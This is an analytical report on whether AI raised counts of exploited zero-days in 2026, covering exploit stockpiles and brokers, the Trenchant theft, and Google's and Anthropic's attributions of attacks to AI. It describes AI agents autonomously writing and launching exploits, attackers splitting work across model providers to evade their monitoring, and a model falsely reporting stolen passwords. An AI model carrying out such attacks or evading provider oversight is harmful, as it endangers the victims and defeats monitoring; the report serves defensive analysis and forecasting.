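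The table gives the holder's stock after five years, assuming that the holder loses an exploit when defenders catch it in use but can reuse one they miss. The 30% rows are for the case where defenders have begun using AI to find and fix the flaws the holder's exploits rely on.

| New exploits a year | Yearly loss to rediscovery | Stock after five years | Entries added to the record each year |
|---|---|---|---|
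| 20 | 5.7% | 227 | 2 or 3 |
| 40 | 5.7% | 316 | 2 or 3 |
| 20 | 30% | 82 | 2 or 3 |
| 40 | 30% | 138 | 2 or 3 |

The largest stock is almost four times the smallest, and the public record is the same for all four.

All this assumes that a holder with more exploits wouldn't use more of them. That is fairly plausible for a government, which has a limited number of targets worth a zero-day and risks exposing an exploit each time it uses one. Some exploits already go unused. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that 99% of its exploits went to customers, but another put its own share at about half. Tierney and colleagues estimated that a US Marine Corps programme that needs at least five working cyber weapons at any time would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. If AI made exploits cheaper, a programme like that could meet the same requirement for less money, and then neither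 its stock nor the count of exploited zero-days would rise.

The assumption is much weaker for criminals. If a gang that uses every exploit it can get could make ten a year instead of five, it would probably use all ten and add five entries to the annual count instead of two or three. A count of zero-days is therefore more likely to reflect uplift to attackers who are short of exploits than to those with large reserves, who are usually more capable.

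### When defenders find the held flaws

A stock of 200 loses about 11 exploits a year at 5.7% and 60 at 30%. The higher rate is an assumption, but it doesn't require an extreme change. If outsiders find flaws k times as fast as before, and the flaws in a stockpile are as easy to find as any others, the yearly loss becomes

1 − 0.943^k

At six times the pace, the loss would be 30%. The US firms with early access to Mythos roughly doubled their disclosures, which would mean losing about 11% of exploits against their products. Microsoft's advisories rose almost tenfold by September 2026, which would mean a loss of about 44% if that pace lasted a year.

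There are good reasons to think these figures are too high. Talos expects the surge to end, and Microsoft rated few of its new flaws critical, so many of them may be useless to a stockpiler. But Ablon and Bogart found nothing about BUSBY's flaws that reliably protected them from discovery. They also note that researchers who use the same techniques may keep finding the same flaws, even those deep in the code. If attackers and defenders use the same few AI models to search the same software, they may well find many of the same flaws.

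There appears to be no published estimate of rediscovery for 2026, nor any figure for what has happened to stockpiles. The closest thing is an informal remark in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), from July, where participants listed duplicate reports among the effects of AI that they had seen. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, so this is what one would expect if rediscovery were rising. But the participants gave no rate, and they also complained about false positives and poor-quality reports. A larger number of reports will contain more duplicates even if the share of flaws that people rediscover stays the same.

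Faster rediscovery could push the count of exploited zero-days in either direction. A stockpile losing 5.7% of its exploits a year would take almost 12 years to shrink by half, but one losing 30% would take less than two. A government that had been saving exploits for a crisis would have a reason to use them while they still worked. Suppose the holder that makes 20 a year starts using 20 a year instead of 5, a rate it could sustain, and defenders still detect half. It would add ten entries a year to the record, four times as many as before, without any help from AI.

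An attacker with no reserve of exploits would be more likely to run short. Suppose it makes and uses five exploits a year, and on average half of those it uses are counted. It then adds 2.5 entries a year. If vendors fix 30% of the flaws before it can attack, it has 3.5 exploits left and adds 1.75 entries. The count would fall even if AI had made this attacker better at writing exploits, as long as defenders had improved more.

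The 22 zero-days that Google counted in August 2026 could therefore include exploits that their holders had kept for years and decided to use before somebody patched the flaws. Nobody has shown that this happened. CVE identifiers don't show how long an exploit was held, because a flaw kept secret since 2019 would normally get a 2026 identifier if it became public in 2026. Investigators would have to date the exploits themselves, for instance by checking whether the code was written for software versions from several years ago.

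## The exploit trade: brokers, spyware vendors and the Trenchant theft

An attacker who can't write an exploit can still buy, copy or steal one. Weaker attackers can therefore start using zero-days without help from AI, and the public counts don't distinguish their attacks from attacks that AI made possible.

### How an exploit reaches its users

Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them. According to ForkLog, they refine exploits into finished products, mostly for intelligence and military agencies. Commercial surveillance vendors, or spyware vendors, sell governments a complete system for breaking into phones and collecting what is on them. James Sadowski of GTIG told Cybersecurity Dive that these vendors often supply everything needed for an attack from start to finish. Their customers have to choose a target but don't need to understand the exploit.

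*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) explains why this market is odd. Customers generally don't say which exploits they want and can't inspect one before paying for it. The exploit may also lose its value at any moment if the software's maker patches the flaw.

Exploits are code, so a seller can supply a second customer at almost no cost. The main reason to limit sales is that each extra user makes the exploit more likely to be discovered. Some sellers have sold subscriptions, which let them send the same exploit to every subscriber. The Stack's *L3Harris manager sold 8 hacking tools made for US* mentions that the US National Security Agency bought a year's subscription to the French exploit seller Vupen in 2012, although it is unclear whether the agency was buying exploits or only keeping track of them.

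One seller may have supplied two groups with an exploit for the WinRAR flaw. Charrier and colleagues found that UNC2165, a criminal group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp, was exploiting the flaw in mid-July 2025, at about the same time as RomCom and before there was a patch. GTIG had never seen UNC2165 use a zero-day to break in. Charrier and colleagues don't say where either group got the exploit. A common supplier seems more likely than two separate discoveries in the same month, though the bug reports that Herr and colleagues studied show that such coincidences happen.

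### The Trenchant theft

Sales of exploits are normally secret, but a criminal case has made one series of them public. Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. By then he had been selling the company's tools to a Russian broker for more than two years.

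Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the terms of Williams's deals, based on court papers. In April 2022 he contacted the broker, Operation Zero, under the name "John Taylor" and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000. Operation Zero promised $2 million for one tool in a December 2023 contract, and $500,000 in three instalments in a June 2025 contract. It generally paid part of the price once it confirmed the code worked, and more if the code kept working. In one case it also agreed to pay $10,000 a month for support. Williams copied the code from Trenchant's isolated network to a portable drive.

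The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025. His contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. The charging document (US Department of Justice, 2025) lists seven trade secrets in its first count, so the second count presumably covers the eighth.

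Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, and it put Williams in charge of overseeing the internal inquiry. Williams kept selling, even after learning that the FBI was investigating, and pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The court ordered $1.3 million in restitution and later added $10 million, according to Zero Day. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

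On the day Williams was sentenced, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates, including a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that the government alleges Operation Zero resold stolen exploits to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero.

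The public court records don't identify the software that the tools attacked, so outsiders can't match the tools to entries in Google's count or CISA's catalog and can't tell whether the theft added eight entries to those lists or none.

### Coruna's three users

The users of another set of exploits, the iPhone hacking kit Coruna, are better known, although its sellers are not. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three groups of users in 2025. In February, GTIG captured parts of the kit that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using against selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group, UNC6353, hid the kit on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China, had put it on a very large number of fake finance and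 cryptocurrency websites, which delivered it to iPhones anywhere in the world.

The criminals left a debugging version on one site, which exposed the exploits and their code names. GTIG found 23 exploits in five complete chains, aimed at versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Comments and log messages in the code suggest that different people wrote different parts. The exploits had detailed comments in native English. The criminals' own program, which searched victims' phones for cryptocurrency wallets, had log messages in Chinese, and GTIG thought a language model might have written some of its comments. If so, AI helped with the stealing, but the exploits, which are much harder to write, came from somebody else. An investigator who had recovered only the criminals' program might have credited AI with the whole attack.

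Coruna may have come from Trenchant. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes two press reports on its origin. A researcher named Cole told WIRED the kit cost millions of dollars to develop and was very likely a US government tool. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch Trenchant developed at least part of it. L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*.

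None of this shows that Williams sold Coruna, although the dates of his sales, 2022 to 2025, are compatible with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) says it is unclear how the kit spread, but suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. Two weeks after its Coruna report, GTIG published a report on DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that, like Coruna, several groups had adopted.

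Coruna's spread hardly shows in the counts. The kit did not work on the latest version of Apple's software, and the first exploit GTIG captured used a browser flaw that Apple had patched more than a year earlier. The kit's passage from spies to criminals put many more people at risk, but it would not be expected to raise Google's count of zero-days. The KEV catalog also omits many of the flaws the kit uses. In GTIG's list, which it says it may still revise, 11 of the 23 exploits have no CVE, so CISA could not have added the flaws they use. CISA did add some of the others in March 2026.

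### Who used the zero-days of 2025

GTIG tied 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted for 2025 to a type of actor. Press reports disagree about how many of these belonged to spyware vendors. Cybersecurity Dive has 15, against 12 for state espionage groups, while The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* has 18 against 15. Both are right, as SecurityWeek makes clear by listing the firm and the likely attributions separately:

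| Type of actor | Firm | Likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Financially motivated groups | not split | not split | 9 |
| All | | | 42 |

The total of 42 includes the likely cases (18 + 15 + 9 = 42), so the vendors' share is 18 of 42, or 43%, rather than 15 of 42, or 36%.

This was the first year in which GTIG attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. GTIG counts exploitation by a vendor's customers under the vendor, and Clement Lecigne of GTIG told The Record that most of these companies "primarily sell to nation-states". Governments may therefore have been behind as many as 33 of the 42, so the change doesn't show that private hackers overtook them. If a government closed its own exploit team and bought spyware instead, GTIG would count its zero-days under vendors rather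 than state groups, even if the government's capabilities stayed the same.

The vendors' lead over state groups is also only three zero-days, and another 48 are unattributed. State groups concentrate on edge devices, where defenders often miss attacks, so their true count could easily be higher than the vendors'.

At least two of the nine zero-days tied to financially motivated groups led to ransomware. Some of these criminals had used zero-days for years. GTIG linked the group FIN11, or groups associated with it, to zero-day exploitation in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the latest case, attackers were breaking into customers of Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available. They claimed a link to the CL0P extortion brand, which has been used mostly by FIN11. A criminal group's use of a zero-day in 2026 is therefore not, by itself, a sign that AI has changed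 anything.

### When bought access looks like AI uplift

A growing trade in exploits makes the previous year a bad stand-in for what attackers would have achieved without AI, though forecasters often use it as one. Suppose a gang uses no zero-days in 2025 and two in 2026, both bought from a broker whose suppliers don't use AI. The gang would have used two without AI as well, so its uplift is zero, but comparing 2026 with 2025 gives an uplift of two.

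The sale of an exploit can raise the count, depending on who held it before. Trenchant's customers were governments, which have reasons to use an exploit sparingly. If a broker sells one of its exploits to a ransomware gang, the gang will probably use it on many companies, and defenders are then more likely to catch it while it is still a zero-day. That adds an entry even though nobody has written a new exploit. Reselling an exploit that defenders have already caught adds no entry, however much harm the new owner does.

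Theft and sharing have similar effects. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese espionage groups seem to be getting better at passing exploits to one another, so that several otherwise separate groups attack the same flaw soon after its disclosure. That would look much like several groups using AI to write their own exploits. The BRICKSTORM attackers went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws. AI could make stolen source code more useful, because a model can read all of it. It would then be hard to tell how much of the gain came from the theft and how much from AI.

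Investigators can sometimes tell the two apart by comparing the exploits. GTIG recognised Coruna at each stage because all three groups used the same unusual JavaScript framework. But this comparison requires captured exploit code, and the counts include only the flaws.

### Do prices reveal what the counts miss?

Prices can reflect exploits that the counts miss, because a buyer pays for an exploit whether or not anyone ever uses or detects it. If AI made exploits much cheaper to produce, more people would offer them, and competition should push prices down, even for exploits that end up in a stockpile.

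Costs seem to be falling fast. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, tested publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint's report, says the models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. The test overstates the savings to an attacker, who would also pay for searches that found nothing and would still have to write the exploit. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW went further, using a public model to build a chain of three Chrome flaws in six days that let it run code on Windows. The article values the chain at $250,000.

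Cheaper production should eventually lower prices, but the public figures are a poor way to see it. These are some of the dated ones:

| Date | Item | Type of figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Stolen Trenchant exploit | Contract | about $240,000 |
| December 2023 | Stolen Trenchant tool | Contract | $2 million |
| March 2025 | Full exploit chain for Telegram | Broker's advertised maximum | $4 million |
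| June 2025 | Stolen Trenchant tool | Contract | $500,000 |
| May 2026 | Joomla zero-day | Criminal's asking price | $80,000 |
| May 2026 | Flaw without a CVE in an unnamed product | Criminal's asking price | $11,000 |

SecurityWeek reported the Telegram offer, which came from Operation Zero. The Joomla price, for a flaw in software that runs websites, comes from Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), and the last price comes from its *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026). We can't infer anything about AI from the fall from $4 million to $11,000, because the products have almost nothing in common. Even within one market, prices depend heavily on the target. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that Nvwa, a now-defunct Chinese buying programme, paid far less for exploits against edge devices than for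 exploits against endpoints such as laptops.

A broker's price list is an advertisement. It gives the most the broker might pay, and a high figure attracts sellers and publicity even if the broker never pays it. The Williams case offers a rare chance to compare an advertised price with a contract. According to court papers, the $2 million contract of December 2023 was consistent with an offer Operation Zero had advertised that September, so at least one public price was real. But Williams received only about a third of the $4 million in the contracts, partly because some payments were not yet due when the FBI stepped in.

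The case also shows how much a tool's price depends on what the buyer gets. Williams estimated that Trenchant lost about $35 million on just two of the eight tools, nearly nine times what Operation Zero had agreed to pay for all eight. Trenchant was selling tools that only the US government and its allies were supposed to have, while Operation Zero was buying copies from a pseudonymous seller.

A lower price wouldn't necessarily mean that attackers were better off, either. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price and is worth only the payoff its buyer expects. A very simple version of this is

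most a buyer will pay = value of a year's access × years the exploit is expected to work

If a year's access is worth $1 million and an exploit is expected to work for two years, a buyer will pay up to $2 million. If defenders start using AI to find flaws and the exploit's expected life falls to one year, the buyer will pay at most $1 million, and attackers are worse off despite the lower price. If AI instead halved the cost of making exploits, competition could also bring the price down to $1 million, but attackers would be better off. A forecaster can't tell from the price alone which of these happened.

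d'Antoine thinks that shorter lives are already changing the market, and proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that buyers must assume it won't last. Shorter lives can also increase demand. A customer who needs constant access to a target has to buy twice as many exploits if each lasts half as long, which could push prices back up. Better defences raise prices too, since a chain that needs three flaws costs more to build than one that needs two. d'Antoine expects rapid swings between oversupply and shortage, so even a large price change in 2026 might not last.

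There appears to be no public evidence of a general fall in exploit prices in 2026, but the available price lists are too old and too few to reveal one. For the broker Crowdfense, Trend Micro's survey of early 2026 relied on a 2024 programme with a total budget of $30 million. Zerodium, a US-based broker, seems to have closed in early 2025, and SecurityWeek found that its website had been reduced to a single page with an encryption key. A forecasting question that relied on Zerodium's prices for resolution would have lost its source. The sanctions on Operation Zero could also change its prices by making sellers more reluctant to deal with it.

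Criminal forums provide more recent data, but of poor quality. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of exploits offered between January and October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress for 15%. Some deals closed within six hours, so an observer who checks once a day would miss them. One advertisement offered five flaws in a single WordPress plugin and another offered seven in several plugins, so the number of offers differs from the number of exploits. BI.ZONE's researchers did not independently confirm that the exploits work as claimed, and only a quarter of the sellers said that theirs worked on current versions.

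Contract prices would be a much better indicator than advertisements, but they rarely become public, and then only after years. A prosecution that began in 2025 revealed the contract that Williams signed in April 2022. With a similar delay, the price in a contract signed in the autumn of 2026 would become public in about 2030.

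## Attributing exploits to AI: Google's cases of 2026

Investigators who capture an exploit, or the machine that launched it, can sometimes tell how the exploit was made, which counts and prices don't show. An AI attribution is a judgement that someone used AI to find a vulnerability or to write or run an exploit. Identifying the attacker is a separate task, which GTIG managed for only 42 of the 90 zero-days of 2025. GTIG published two notable AI attributions in 2026: one in May for a zero-day, based on the style of some code, and one in November for n-days, based on evidence from an attacker's own server.

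### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. GTIG found the exploit, a Python script, among those of prominent cybercriminals who had teamed up to plan a mass attack. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step that usually asks for a one-time code, in a popular open-source tool for managing servers through a web browser. It worked only with a valid username and password, so the criminals would also have needed stolen or guessed credentials.

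GTIG based its attribution on the exploit script's code. The script was full of docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code, written in the tone of a tutorial. It also had detailed help menus, a textbook layout, a tidy block of code for printing coloured text, and a made-up score on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. The score is probably the strongest sign of AI use. A flaw normally gets its score when it is disclosed, and criminals have little reason to rate their own secret exploit, but a language model may well add a rating because published write-ups usually have one.

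GTIG has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help both discover the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The evidence that AI helped with the discovery is weaker than the evidence that it helped with the exploit. Someone could find a flaw by reading the source code and then ask a chatbot to write the script, which would have the same docstrings and menus. The main evidence for AI's role in the discovery is the type of flaw. The tool's developer had assumed that certain requests could be trusted and hard-coded an exception into the login process. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it crashes, tend to miss such mistakes because nothing crashes. Language models are good at finding exceptions that contradict the rest of the code, but so are experienced human reviewers. GTIG gives no error rate for such judgements, so it is hard to say how often its high confidence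 is misplaced.

GTIG does not believe the criminals used Gemini, Google's model. It does not say which model they used, and it could not have searched the logs of other companies or of a model running on the criminals' own computers. It also withheld the names of the criminals and the product.

Press reports were more definite than GTIG. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called it the first confirmed case, and the headline of SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* implied that the criminals had used it in a real attack. GTIG's own summary leaves this unclear, since it describes a threat actor "using" the exploit but then says that Google's discovery may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably hindered its use.

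### Was the flaw counted?

Whether the flaw belongs in the public records depends on what the criminals did with the script. If GTIG stopped the attack before it began, the flaw doesn't qualify for Google's count, whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, so the flaw could qualify for the KEV catalog if the criminals tried the script on a real target and it failed because of their own errors, but not if they tested it only on their own machines.

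Outsiders can't look the flaw up either, because GTIG gave no CVE. The closest public match is in Webmin, a tool for managing Unix servers. Webmin's security page lists a two-factor bypass, fixed in version 2.640, that works only if the attacker has the right username and password. The page credits finders for every other flaw listed for that release, but not for this one. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56022* (2026), Webmin skipped the second login step for any program that identified itself as "webmin", which fits GTIG's description of a hard-coded exception. The timing fits too, since heise online's *Server Admin Tool* covered the patch in May.

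The match is only an inference, and no public source appears to confirm it. CISA's *VA-26-169-02* (2026), a June advisory on Webmin, credits an outside researcher, not Google, with reporting the bypass. That is weak evidence against the match, because two people can find the same flaw.

If the product was Webmin, the flaw is not in CISA's catalog, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42210*. CIRCL gives CISA's assessment of 29 May as no known exploitation, and heise online found no reports from Webmin's developers of attacks. The bypass has two CVEs, so anyone who counts by identifier could count it twice. If the product was something else, there is no way to check whether the flaw is in the catalog. In either case, the first zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI would have added at most one or two entries to a yearly count that has recently been between 60 and 100.

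### The framework of November 2026

The November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attacker's staging server (a machine for preparing and launching attacks) that was open to the internet. The server held exploit_agent, a software framework that let several AI agents work together. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that when the makers of popular web applications announced a patch, exploit_agent compared the code from before and after, looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it, without needing human approval for any step. GTIG had never seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation to this extent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) notes that two months earlier GTIG had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

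This evidence is much stronger than May's because GTIG found the system that wrote the exploits, instead of inferring from the style of a script that a model had been involved. The framework was connected to several commercial models and to others that ran locally. A comment in Russian in its configuration file labelled the models' access keys "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Another comment, which Riley quotes, was an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like advice from a chatbot that had helped to write the file. The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator had carried out real attacks. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

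What exploit_agent itself achieved is less clear. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a hacked website. Some or all of the stolen data could have come from attacks with those scripts. The press accounts don't report how many websites exploit_agent broke into or which flaws it used, and the word "pilot" suggests that the operator was still testing it.

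Because exploit_agent worked from patches, every flaw it attacked was an n-day. However long it ran, it would not have added to Google's count of zero-days. It also would not have added to CISA's catalog if other attackers had already exploited the same flaws. According to Riley, GTIG thinks n-days may suit AI better than zero-days because a patch limits the amount of code to search.

Riley also describes a case in which most of the harm would not appear in the records. In late August 2026 attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management software. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and investigators believe the attackers behind it also used language models to write their exploits. The two flaws already qualified as exploited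 zero-days by then, so the hundreds of later victims added nothing to the count.

### What model providers can see

AI companies have a different kind of evidence because they can read what attackers typed and what the model did in response. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) relied on such records and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 technology, finance, chemical and government organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group automated 80 to 90% of the intrusion work. The victims could not have calculated that figure because each saw only the traffic that reached its own network.

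Anthropic did not report that the group used a zero-day. It said the attackers relied mostly on open-source security-testing tools, and that the model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. So although a state group had AI do most of the work in an espionage campaign, nothing in Anthropic's account would have added to Google's zero-day count for 2025.

AI providers often see only part of what an attacker does. In its May report, GTIG described a Chinese-linked group, UNC5673, that used software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. If a group spreads one operation across several companies, each sees a fragment that may look harmless. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini that it was an expert in embedded devices and asked it to search a router's software for flaws that would let an outsider run code without logging in. Nobody can tell from the prompt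 alone whether the group found such a flaw or attacked anyone with it. To link the prompt to an entry in Google's count, somebody would have to match it to an exploit or a victim.

The number of published cases depends on what the companies choose to publish. The malware library Malpedia lists one group under Anthropic's espionage report and 37 under Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. The first report was about a single campaign and the second was a collection of cases, so the difference does not mean that misuse grew 37-fold in a year.

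### Models that attackers run themselves

An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware leaves no logs with any provider. Defenders might still recover an exploit that the model wrote. The criminals in the May case left the docstrings and the invented score in theirs, but an attacker can delete these in a minute or tell the model to leave them out.

Coding style is also becoming less informative because so many programmers now have AI write their code. Style may show that a model wrote a script without showing that the model did anything difficult, as in the Coruna case.

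A captured machine can reveal a private model, since the model or its records may be stored there. But investigators usually gain access to such a machine only when the attacker makes a mistake. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned of one operation because the attacker's AI agent, told to start a file server, picked the wrong folder and put the operator's whole home directory online. Markovic quotes GTIG as saying that today's attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", so they are easier to catch than a careful person would be. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and noisy tools. An intelligence agency that ran its own model on an isolated network and cleaned up the code before using it might not appear among them.

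A confession could fill this gap, because a defendant could describe a private model they used and say whether the attack would have been possible without it. But none of the cases here rests on a confession, and confessions are rare and slow. Peter Williams pleaded guilty to selling Trenchant's exploits more than three years after his first deal, and many state hackers will never face a court. Attackers may also lie about AI's role. A defendant might blame AI to seem less responsible, and a seller of hacking tools might exaggerate its role to attract buyers.

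### Single cases and a rate

Investigators can attribute some attacks to AI with little doubt, as Anthropic's records and the servers that GTIG and Unit 42 examined show. But these cases don't show what share of all attacks, or of all exploited zero-days, involved AI.

The nearest thing to a rate is Rapid7's finding of AI in 8% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026. How this relates to the true share depends on two kinds of error:

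reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of AI-assisted incidents that investigators recognise as such. The false-alarm rate is the share of other incidents that they wrongly attribute to AI. Here are some combinations that would all produce a reported share of 8%:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 10% |
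| 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 5% | 9% |
| 40% | 8% | 0% |

There appears to be no published estimate of either error rate, so the 8% is compatible with AI being used in most incidents or in hardly any. A rise to 16% next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, since investigators might have become twice as good at recognising AI. The figure also covers incidents in general, whereas a forecaster would need the share of exploits that AI wrote in order to adjust a count of zero-days.

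In a statement on 24 November 2026, reported by CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but it gave no rate. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The statement is evidence of uplift in the number of attempts per attacker, one of the four factors in the harm formula of Murray and colleagues. But attacks that ordinary patching and password security would stop mostly don't involve zero-days, so they would barely affect Google's count.

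The FBI's account of one tool fits that timing. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that since at least August attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses AI agents for security testing, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. Some of the rise since September may be due to AI use becoming easier to recognize. An investigator who finds traces of a well-known AI framework can attribute the attack to AI much more confidently than one who finds a script that a chatbot might have written.

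CVE records have no standard tag for AI involvement, so a forecaster can't avoid these problems by counting tagged CVEs. The machine-readable version of CISA's Webmin advisory is typical. It has fields for the type of flaw, its severity, the affected versions, the fix and the person who reported it, and a code for whether CISA knows of any exploitation, but nothing for AI. The KEV catalog has a mark for ransomware but none for AI.

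Even if someone added a tag, it would be hard to use, because several groups may attack the same flaw with different exploits. If, for example, RomCom wrote its WinRAR exploit by hand and the second group had AI write another, a yes-or-no tag on the WinRAR flaw could not record both facts. The tag would also have to distinguish how someone found the flaw from how someone exploited it. Otherwise it would confuse defenders' use of AI with attackers' use, since a researcher might use AI to find a flaw that attackers later exploit with code they wrote themselves.

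### AI use without uplift

Even a perfect record of which attackers used AI would not measure uplift. The operation that Unit 42 uncovered is a good example because so much of the evidence survived. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected the Chinese model DeepSeek to an agent framework called Hermes. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched the internet for Langflow installations. It found 84, one of which ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit failed because that installation lacked a setting the exploit needed.

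The agent then did its own research and switched to n8n, a program for automating office tasks. A search turned up 25,209 installations in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but it couldn't break into any. The same operator also carried out separate attacks that Unit 42 describes as manual, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix's networking equipment and running commands on 11 servers through a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool.

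A tally of AI-assisted attacks would include the failed Langflow and n8n attempts but not the manual attacks that succeeded. The targets and flaws were different, so this doesn't show that AI made the operator worse. Unit 42 estimates the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, and thinks it would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings.

AI may also have contributed to the manual attacks. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full access to the folders used for developing exploits. But the operator had set Codex not to store its responses, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks notable. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the operation. Even with the operator's files and help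 from a model provider, investigators could not establish whether AI had contributed to the successful attacks.

GTIG comes closer to a claim about uplift in its discussion of APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to have AI analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG thinks this gave the group a larger arsenal than it could practically have managed without AI. That is a judgement about the outcome without AI, the missing term in the uplift formula, and it is plausible because the work is tedious and easy to automate. But GTIG doesn't say how many exploits the group would otherwise have had, or whether it used the extra ones. Many of them may also not work, as Markovic reports that defenders now face a flood of AI-written exploits that don't.

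The May exploit raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose GTIG is right about everything, including how the flaw was discovered, and the mass attack had gone ahead. The uplift from AI would still depend on what the criminals would have done without it. They might have found the flaw themselves a month later, bought a different exploit, or used their stolen passwords on servers without two-factor authentication.

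## Five draft questions tested against the 2026 data

The flaws in these counts matter to a forecaster if they change how a question resolves or how much one can learn about uplift from the answer. Both can happen with questions a careful person might have written at the start of 2026. A few real forecasts have already been scored against similar counts and had some of the same problems.

### Forecasts already made about the counts

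In January 2022, the security blogger magoo asked 17 people how many zero-days Project Zero's list would show for that year (*Forecasting in-the-wild 0days*, 2022). Averaging their answers gave a 90% interval of about 29 to 74. The list had 36 when magoo scored the forecast, and Google's later figures for 2022 were 41, 62 and 63. All four counts fall within the interval, mainly because it was so wide.

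*Forecasting in-the-wild 0days* (magoo, 2023) reports that the next panel, of 11 people, gave an interval of about 26 to 55 for 2023. Google's review of that year counted 97, but it used the merged list, which has a looser definition, so whether the panel was badly wrong depends on which Google list one uses. The 2022 panel had discussed the related question of whether changes in what vendors disclose could move the count more than changes in what attackers do.

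According to Trend Micro (2026), the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international non-profit, projected about 290 to 300 KEV additions for 2026. CISA was roughly on that pace at midyear, with 146 additions by the end of June, but it then sped up and reached 324 by 27 November. In July, a month before the autumn jump began, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarized FIRST's midyear update and described the number of flaws that matter most, including those in the KEV catalog, as largely flat.

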